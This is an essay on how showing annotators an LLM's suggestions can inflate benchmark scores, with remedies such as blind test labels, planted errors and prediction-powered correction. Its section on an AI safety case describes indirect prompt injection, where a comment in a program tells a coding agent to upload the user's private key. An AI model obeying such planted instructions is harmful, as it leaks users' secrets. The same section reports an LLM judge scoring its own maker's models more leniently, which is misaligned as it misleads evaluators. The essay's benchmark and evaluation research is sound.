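Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, tested machine suggestions for annotating Czech grammar. Four annotators worked in two fixed pairs on eight texts of 1,250 words each. For each text, one pair corrected a parser's output while the other worked from scratch, and the pairs then swapped roles. Some texts came with further aids, such as automatic checks for rule violations.

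The researchers measured bias as a loss of accuracy and found none. On the texts without further aids, annotators who corrected the parser chose the right head and relation for 95.0% of words, compared with 94.5% for those who worked from scratch. Agreement on the type of relation was also higher with the parser's help (kappa of 0.99 versus 0.96). Across all the texts, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

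The correct answers came from comparing all four versions of each text, and the people who had set the guidelines resolved the differences. This check is fairly strong, because it would miss an accepted parser error only if both annotators who worked from scratch had made the same mistake. It would be stronger if the people resolving the differences had not known which versions started from the parser, but Mikulová and colleagues don't mention this precaution.

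Mikulová and colleagues compared the parser's output with the final answers, but not separately with the assisted and the independent labels, so their results don't show whether assistance would have inflated its score. Two equally accurate sets of labels can still give a parser different scores, because any of its errors that annotators leave in the labels count in its favour. Berzak and colleagues did make the separate comparison in their English parsing experiment, and both parsers scored higher against the assisted labels.

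In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) studied a task with more room for judgement. Professional translators marked the errors in German translations of English passages and gave each translation a score out of 100. In the assisted version, a program based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors, and the translators could delete or change these marks or add their own. They chose the score themselves.

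| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored below the original | 86% | 76% |
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |

To test whether people accepted the program's output blindly, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. One sentence became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Assisted translators marked more of these planted errors than unassisted ones, but were less likely to score the damaged version below the original. They also made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. They accepted 84% of the program's marks in documents just before a planted error and 73% in documents just after one. The researchers concluded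 that automation bias was low.

These checks show that people were still reading and could notice errors the program had missed, but not how often they approved a wrong mark. That matters because the program was designed to mark too much rather than too little, and it marked 1.51 errors per passage on its own, close to the assisted translators' 1.63. The extra errors could be real ones that unaided translators had overlooked, or false alarms that assisted translators had accepted.

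Other professionals had already annotated the same translations under a more detailed scheme. The assisted scores for individual passages correlated with theirs more closely than the unassisted scores did, which is the best evidence that the assisted scores were better. A shared bias towards GPT-4 can't easily explain this result, because those professionals had not worked from the program's marks.

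The study ranked translation systems and did not test the assisting program. One of those systems, however, also used GPT-4, and it came first in both the assisted ranking and the program's own ranking. It may have been the best translator, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same LLM, and they advise against using their procedure to evaluate automatic metrics. Their evidence supports using assistance to compare translation systems unrelated to the assistant, and does not extend to scoring the assistant itself.

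### Whether the crowd is still independent

Crowd workers may already be consulting models, in which case the independent labels are partly assisted too. Estimates of how often this happens vary. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used LLMs on a summarisation task, which suits LLMs unusually well. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a later survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used LLMs for open-ended questions.

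For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and asked them at the end whether they had used AI. Based on this evidence, they flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for AI use. They flagged nobody in another Prolific group, which they had asked not to use AI. The method can miss people who retype an AI's answer and wrongly flag people who write their own answers in another program, but these errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the platforms.

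*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a newer study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for software that completes a whole survey without a person. It detected such software in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% from any other platform. Most of the detected responses looked like they came from scripted bots rather than LLMs. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the detector to them. The study also found signs that people were using LLMs to help with open-ended or difficult questions, so the 1% is not an estimate of how many workers consult a chatbot.

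None of these studies measured LLM use in labelling. The most useful clue is a multiple-choice comprehension question in Xu and Malkin's survey. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the participants flagged for LLM use did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and answered the multiple-choice questions carelessly themselves. A trial registered as *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* may provide more direct evidence, since it is designed to give about 3,000 people on Prolific tasks that include data labelling.

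The distinction between copying and carelessness matters because they usually have opposite effects on a good model's score. Workers who copy a chatbot's labels raise the scores of similar models, while those who click at random lower a good model's score by adding errors unrelated to any model's.

Majority voting protects labels when few workers copy, but not when many do. Suppose, pessimistically, that every worker flagged in Xu and Malkin's survey would also copy all their labels from a chatbot. If a project randomly assigned five workers to each item, copiers would form a majority on about 0.5% of items at Prolific's rate and on 97% at Mechanical Turk's. Even at Prolific's rate, a copied vote could decide an item on which the other four workers were tied.

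Schroeder and colleagues recruited their experiment's control group from Prolific. If some of its members had secretly used a chatbot similar to GPT-4, their labels would have been closer to GPT-4's than independent labels would have been. The true effect of suggestions on F1 would then be larger than the measured 0.32. Hidden LLM use makes a crowd baseline less trustworthy, but it can't explain why the score was higher with assisted labels.

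### Checking a crowd against a blind expert

Researchers can check the quality of crowd workers' labels even if they can't watch them work. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, using comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Six workers recruited through Prolific decided whether comments were hostile to immigrants, as opposed to critical of immigration policy. The study used the majority vote as the reference label for 1,200 comments that at least three workers had labelled. A specialist then labelled 120 of these comments without seeing the workers' answers.

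The specialist agreed with the majority of workers on 88.3% of the comments (kappa of 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the specialist and an individual worker, but only 0.47 between two workers. Individual workers were noisy, but they shared enough judgement for their majority vote to come close to an expert's.

The check was small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 93%. It also doesn't show who was right about the 14 comments where the specialist and the majority differed. More importantly, it tested the quality of the labels rather than their independence, so six workers who had all copied a good LLM could have passed it just as easily.

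Models had also influenced which comments people saw. An LLM selected the comments that mentioned immigration, and the researchers used GPT-5.2's labels to increase the share of hostile comments in the sample. They also relied on GPT-5.2 to check 500 of the excluded comments, and it found none about immigration. A blind expert who labels comments from the filtered pool can't find relevant comments that the filter wrongly removed.

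### Facts and interpretations

A writer who uses "they" usually has a particular person or group in mind, so whether it refers to one person or several has an answer that doesn't depend on the annotators. When an LLM's suggestion helps more annotators find that answer, the labels improve. In other tasks, annotators judge how a text comes across, and careful readers may disagree.

Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this kind in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*. Twenty-four linguistics students read transcripts of TED talks and decided whether each sentence expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing, and another labelled it as a judgement of behaviour. The researchers preferred the first label but admitted that the sentence might imply both.

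The students often agreed poorly, while the LLMs came closer to the labels of a trained linguist, with an F1 of 0.77 after further training. But the gold standard was that one linguist's labels, and the team had chosen the prompt that best matched them. A model can therefore reproduce one expert's reading fairly well, but the students weren't necessarily wrong wherever they differed from it. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed relatively well with each other but poorly with the linguist.

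When several readings are reasonable, a study should also record the spread of answers. Suppose that three of five annotators hear distrust of doctors in a resident's remark and two don't. All five then tick that label after seeing it suggested. The majority label and the model's F1 stay the same, but the record no longer shows that two of the five understood the remark differently.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest keeping such uncertainty in the results by counting every ambiguous text first as lacking the label and then as having it, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the label's frequency. If 30 of 100 texts clearly have the label, 50 clearly lack it and 20 are ambiguous, the frequency is between 30% and 50%. If LLM suggestions led annotators to agree on all 20, the results would show a single figure instead of that range, even though the texts would still be ambiguous.

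Some disagreement comes from bad instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task with clearer rules, alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A model's suggestions might produce a similar rise by giving everyone the same working rule. But that rule may never be written down, in which case other researchers can't read it and object to it as they could with a codebook.

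Disagreement can be useful even when a task has definite answers. In Hartmann's experiment, people explained the comments they disagreed about, and their explanations revealed inconsistencies in the categories. If suggestions had led everyone to the same answers, Hartmann might not have found these inconsistencies.

### Letting blind judges choose

LLM suggestions can raise a score by the same amount whether they correct labeling mistakes or introduce them, so researchers have to examine the labels that changed. For each item where the independent and assisted labels differ, they can show both to new judges in random order. The judges should not know where either label came from or have seen the model's output for the item. The suggestions mostly corrected mistakes if the judges usually prefer the assisted labels, and mostly introduced them if the judges usually prefer the independent ones.

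For a yes-or-no task, the judges' choices also divide the rise into correction and inflation. Suppose assisted labels raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and every changed label moved towards the model's answer. If the judges choose the assisted label for 70% of the changed items, seven of the ten points are correction and three are inflation. Keeping only the changes the judges supported gives a score of 87%. If they choose each label half the time, the assisted labels are no more accurate overall than the independent ones, even though the model's score rose by ten points. A rise in F1 can't be divided by simple proportion, so researchers would have to recalculate F1 with the labels the judges chose.

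Blind judges preferred the human-based labels in Berzak's parsing experiment, while the person who re-judged disputed citations from TREC agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors. These results mean we can't assume in advance that either kind of label is better. Schroeder and colleagues had no such judges, so their experiment can't show how much of GPT-4's gain came from corrected labels.

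The judges need to know the subject well enough to recognise a plausible mistake, and they should be people, because another LLM may make the same errors as the first. When an item can have several labels, the judges should assess each disputed label separately, because a longer list may look more thorough. On interpretive tasks, the judges may disagree. If clearer instructions don't settle the disagreement, there may be no single correct label, and the researchers should report the model's score under both readings.

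## How to keep labels independent and measure the inflation

### Labelling the test set blind

A team can use model suggestions for its training data and still have people label the test set without seeing any model's output. This is the strongest design available, and it often adds little time because test sets tend to be much smaller than training sets. Suppose a project needs 10,000 training labels and 1,000 test labels, and labelling from scratch takes 1.7 times as long as correcting suggestions, roughly as in the Czech grammar study. Labelling the test set from scratch then adds about 6% to the total time, compared with using suggestions for both sets.

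A model can easily influence annotators even when they aren't meant to see its labels. The software may sort items by the model's confidence, or a file name may contain the model's answer. Crowd workers may consult a chatbot on their own, so the instructions should ask them not to. Annotators who have spent a week correcting training labels may repeat the model's labeling patterns in the test set, as some of the medical experts in Schulz's study seem to have done. They should label the test set first, or other people should label it.

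Blind labels can still contain errors that the model shares, and they can be very noisy. Dietz objects in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that blind grading leaves people without support in a slow, tedious task. Two annotators may interpret the same instructions differently, and people tend to refine their criteria as they grade, so an annotator's hundredth label may follow a different rule from the first.

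In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two annotators, a non-expert and a professional team, labelled 90 items from abstracts without seeing any model's labels. They had step-by-step decision procedures and worked examples, but their kappa was only 0.17. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 on the same items, so a researcher who looked only at the models would have thought the categories were clear. The study's remedy is to use fewer labels with checkable criteria, and to measure agreement between people before scoring any judge against them.

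### Judging first and seeing the model afterwards

Annotators can also label each item before seeing the model's answer, then revise their label after seeing it. The software should lock the first label and store both versions. Researchers can then score the model against the first labels and use the revised ones for other purposes, such as training.

This takes as long as blind labelling, plus the time for revisions, but the team learns which suggestions changed people's minds and can send those items to a blind judge. The revised answers are not independent, as the courtroom experiments showed, so they shouldn't replace the first answers in the evaluation.

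If annotators see the model's answer after every item, they may learn its tendencies, which would make their initial answers on later items less independent than those on early items. Collecting all the initial answers before showing any suggestions avoids this, but annotators who know they will see suggestions later may still put less effort into their initial answers.

### Taking suggestions from an unrelated model

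If a project can't afford blind labels, it can at least show annotators suggestions from a model unrelated to the ones it will test. This costs almost nothing, but Berzak's parsing experiment suggests that it removes only part of the inflation.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* for models that judge search results without human assessors. They suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation, but warn that bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping text. They consider it more robust to have several models vote, excluding any model related to the system being evaluated.

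That rule is harder to apply when annotators see the suggestions. Leaving out a different model for each system would mean showing them a different set of suggestions each time, so the systems would no longer be scored against the same reference labels. A project testing many systems would probably have to settle for one outside model and accept that some systems are more similar to it than others.

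### Planting wrong suggestions

A team can test whether annotators approve suggestions without checking them by planting some that it knows to be wrong. Dietz and colleagues propose this safeguard, modelled on vigilance tests in security work, and suggest rewarding annotators who catch the errors, but they do not test the safeguard. Experiments such as Dratsch's mammogram study have used deliberately wrong suggestions to study their effect, not to monitor annotators in a labelling project.

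Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of the inflation. If annotators accept a share a of the model's wrong suggestions and keep all the correct ones, its measured accuracy M is again A + a(1 − A), where A is its true accuracy. Solving for A gives

A = (M − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose annotators accept 20 of 50 planted errors and the model's measured accuracy is 94%. The acceptance rate *a* is then 40%, and the estimated true accuracy is 90%. Because *a* is estimated from only 50 planted errors, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 92%.

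A larger uncertainty is whether annotators accept planted errors as often as the model's own. Randomly flipping a correct label often produces an obvious mistake, while a good model's errors are more plausible and, as in the emissions experiment, harder to catch. If annotators in the example accept 60% of the model's real errors, its true accuracy is 85%. It would be better to plant mistakes that a similar model has made on items whose correct labels experts have already settled.

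The planted items take annotation time, and the team has to remove them or restore their correct labels afterwards. They may also change how people work. Zouhar's translators accepted fewer of the program's marks just after a planted error. Greater vigilance improves the labels, but it makes the measured acceptance rate a less reliable estimate of the rate in a project that plants no errors.

### Letting people decide what matters

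In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz prefers to have people decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and have a model search the answers for them. For a question about a medicine, an expert might list the correct dose and two dangerous interactions. The model then checks hundreds of answers against that list, so the expert doesn't have to give each long answer an overall score.

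The expert writes the list without seeing a suggested verdict that could anchor their judgment, and the same list can be used to evaluate every system. Dietz's group is also working on ways to help experts write these lists while still letting them take the initiative. The article describes work in progress and does not compare this approach with blind labelling, so the case for it still rests mostly on argument.

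The model's matching can also be wrong, and checking it requires a sample of blind human matches. Another weakness is that an LLM may be able to guess the list. To test this, Dietz and colleagues suggest having an LLM predict the list, replacing the human list with the prediction, and seeing how the rankings change. If an LLM drafts the list and people only edit it, the list is again an LLM-assisted label.

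This approach works much better for evaluating long generated answers than for the labelling tasks in most of the experiments. An expert could define "Basing decisions on data" for the New York vaccine quotes, but the task tests whether a model can decide which quotes fit that definition. If GPT-4 made those decisions for the reference labels, scoring GPT-4 against them would be circular.

### Correcting a large assisted set with a small blind sample

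Many projects already have a large set of assisted labels. They can estimate the inflation by having new people label a random sample blind.

In an invented example, a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on 2,000 assisted items. The team draws 200 further items at random from the same source. One group labels them with suggestions and another labels them blind, with these results:

| | Model matches blind label | Model doesn't match blind label | Total |
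|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches assisted label | 159 | 22 | 181 |
| Model doesn't match assisted label | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The model's accuracy on these 200 items is 0.905 with assisted labels and 0.81 with blind ones. The estimated inflation is therefore 0.095, and subtracting it from the result on the large set gives

0.90 − (0.905 − 0.81) = 0.805

The uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes mostly from the small sample. The two scores differ on 25 of its 200 items, 22 in one direction and 3 in the other, so the estimated inflation has a standard error of √[(0.125 − 0.095²) ÷ 200], or 0.024. The accuracy on the 2,000 assisted items has a standard error of 0.007. Together they give the corrected estimate a standard error of about 0.025. The 200 blind labels alone give an accuracy of 0.81 with a standard error of 0.028.

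The assisted labels have therefore added very little. Without them, the team would have needed about 246 blind labels instead of 200 to reach a standard error of 0.025, so the 2,200 assisted labels added only as much precision as about 46 more blind ones. If blind labelling takes 1.7 times as long, the team could have produced almost 1,300 more blind labels in the same working time and reached a standard error of about 0.010. A team that already has assisted labels may as well use them, but a team still planning its test set should spend the money on blind labels.

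The sample is more useful for measuring the inflation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.05 to 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Smaller effects need larger samples. If the true inflation were 0.02 and the two scores differed on 5% of items, it would take about 500 items just to make the standard error half the size of the effect.

This calculation is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. The cheap labels usually come straight from a model, but the methods can use any prediction of the trusted label, including an assisted label. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the problem as a choice between a small human sample, which is unbiased but noisy, and a large automatic one, which is less noisy but may be biased. The methods use the human sample to correct the automatic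 one.

Without that correction, a large sample can give a misleadingly precise estimate. The 2,000 assisted labels in the example have a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.913, far from the blind result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the approach, found that intervals that treated a model's predictions as correct missed the true value in every real-data application it tried.

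The general formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), also lets researchers choose how much weight to put on the cheap labels. In the terms of the example, it is

corrected accuracy = λ × 0.90 + (0.81 − λ × 0.905)

where λ is the weight. With λ = 1 this is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the blind labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the cheap labels are, and a well-chosen λ never makes it less precise than the blind labels alone. Here the best value is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.807 and a standard error of 0.024.

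*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit by effective sample size, the number of trusted labels that would give the same precision on their own. With the best weight, the 200 blind labels in the example have an effective sample size of about 270. Unlimited assisted labels would raise that only to about 280, because the assisted result for an item predicts the blind result only moderately well.

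The correction is most precise when the two scores rarely differ, which is also when there is little inflation to correct. If they had differed on only 6 of the 200 items, with assisted accuracy at 0.83, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.015, as good as with 700 blind labels, but the inflation would have been only two points. Researchers who know roughly how closely the two kinds of label agree can estimate in advance how many trusted labels they need, using formulas such as those in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

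The blind items must be a random sample from the same population as the large set, and annotators should also be randomly assigned to work with or without suggestions. The standard errors are calculated as if items were independent, so they will be too small if a handful of people did all the labelling. The result estimates the score the model would have got against blind labels, which may themselves be wrong.

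Accuracy is easier to correct than F1 because it is a simple average. For F1, researchers have to correct the rates of true positives, false positives and false negatives separately and then recalculate the score. This is difficult for rare labels. If a label applies to 5% of items, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten examples of it. Researchers can include more items that are likely to have the label, as long as they record each item's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

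Evaluators can reuse the blind labels to score any later model, but they have to recalculate the correction for each one, because the assisted labels inflate some models' scores more than others.

### When a model chooses what people label

Takehi and colleagues combine human and model labels for a different purpose, which is to build a large collection for ranking search systems on a small budget. In their method, LARA, an LLM estimates how likely each document is to be relevant, and people judge the documents whose relevance is least certain. After each judgement, LARA uses a simple statistical model to adjust the LLM's probabilities based on how they relate to people's answers. The adjusted probabilities affect which document people judge next and the final labels for documents that nobody judges.

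LARA's labels ranked 131 search systems much as the full human labels did (Kendall's tau of 0.889) in a test on TREC's 1999 collection where people judged one document in 32. Labels from the LLM alone reached 0.788 and misplaced one system by 99 places, compared with 36 for LARA. Applying the same human effort to randomly chosen documents raised tau only to 0.792. LARA's advantage was smaller with a better prompt, and on two other collections the LLM alone reached about 0.95.

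Takehi and colleagues ran these tests on existing TREC labels, so the assessors had never seen the LLM's estimates. In a new project, the human labels would be independent only if the interface hid the LLM's estimates from the assessors.

Even then, the human labels would be a poor sample for measuring inflation, because they come from the items that were hardest for the model. A direct comparison would make the model look worse than it is, and most of its confident mistakes would go unchecked. The choice of each item also depends on earlier answers. Most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, though some newer methods allow adaptive choices. A project that uses LARA could set aside part of its budget for a random blind sample. It would need such a sample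 to score the labelling model itself, since that model supplied most of the labels.

### A worked case from AI safety

AI agents that can run commands and edit files are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a comment in a program might contain an instruction to upload the user's private security key. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on such attacks. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. It judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average.

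GPT-4o-mini was also one of the 19 models under test, so the team checked its judgements in two ways. The team first had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same 2,996 runs. Compared with the other two, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards the rest. This bias was small compared with the differences between models, whose rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

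But three judges can make the same mistake, so the team also asked three people to label 219 runs. The people saw the task, the injected instruction and the agent's transcript, but never a judge's verdict. A program checked that their files did not reveal any labels. Their definitions matched those in the judge's instructions, so disagreements were unlikely to come from different ideas of what counted as a successful attack.

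| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.85 |
| Majority of the three judges with the human consensus | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone with the human consensus | 0.53 |

GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human annotators thought the agent had complied with the attack. If the annotators had seen its verdicts first, they might have accepted some of those misses, and the judge would have looked more reliable. The blind labels therefore exposed a weakness in how the benchmark's main results were measured. They also support using the three-judge majority instead, which comparing the judges only with one another could not have done.

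The size of the weakness is harder to establish. The team drew 119 of the runs at random and chose the other 100 from runs on which the three judges disagreed. Choosing disputed runs is an efficient way to find errors, but they made up only 9.1% of the larger set. If a judge were wrong on 40% of disputed runs and 5% of the others, its error rate would be about 23% in a sample where half of the runs are disputed, but only 8% in the larger set. GPT-4o-mini's kappa would probably be higher on typical runs too.

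Nguyen and colleagues recorded each run's chance of selection and warn that estimates for the whole benchmark need weighting. The published 19.6% is the single judge's uncorrected count, but with those weights they could correct it in the same way as the accuracy in the invented example.

By contrast, annotators for *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, saw the LLM judge's written evidence before deciding whether each response passed. The judge agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.63 versus 0.56), and the paper treats it as equivalent to another annotator. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the judge's evidence had influenced the annotators. The paper does state what they saw, so readers can take this into account.

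### What a paper should disclose

Readers can't count on finding that information. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, all from leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked for 20 details that would help someone understand or repeat the evaluation, and gave credit for any mention, however brief. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported 7.

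| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of items annotated | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines given to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Annotation interface or its code | 28% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 10% |
| Filtering of poor-quality annotations | 6% |

The review's 37-question codebook doesn't cover whether annotators saw another model's verdict on the text. We therefore don't know how often papers disclose this, even though half of the papers reviewed also used LLM judges. Fewer than a third of the papers included a picture of the interface, which would often show whether annotators saw such a verdict.

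A paper should state who labelled the items and what each group saw. If annotators saw a model's suggestions, the paper should name the model and version, explain how that model is related to the systems under test, and give the prompt. It should also say whether the suggestions appeared before or after the annotator's first answer, whether the form was already filled in, and whether doing nothing counted as agreement. If a model chose the items, the paper should say so.

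Most of this fits into a few sentences. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, explains in one sentence that its second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM judge's. A fuller statement for the invented example might read: "Annotators saw the tested model's label, already filled in, for 2,000 items. Other annotators labelled 200 randomly chosen items without seeing any model's output. The model's accuracy was 0.90 on the first set and 0.81 on the second."

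A paper should give both scores wherever it reports its main result, because a reader who sees only the 0.90 cannot work out the 0.81. The released data should also mark each label as independent or assisted, as NIST's does for TREC 2024, so that other researchers can recalculate the scores. If a project has no independent labels, it should describe its result as agreement with labels that people made after seeing the model's suggestions, and avoid comparing that result with scores from blind test sets.
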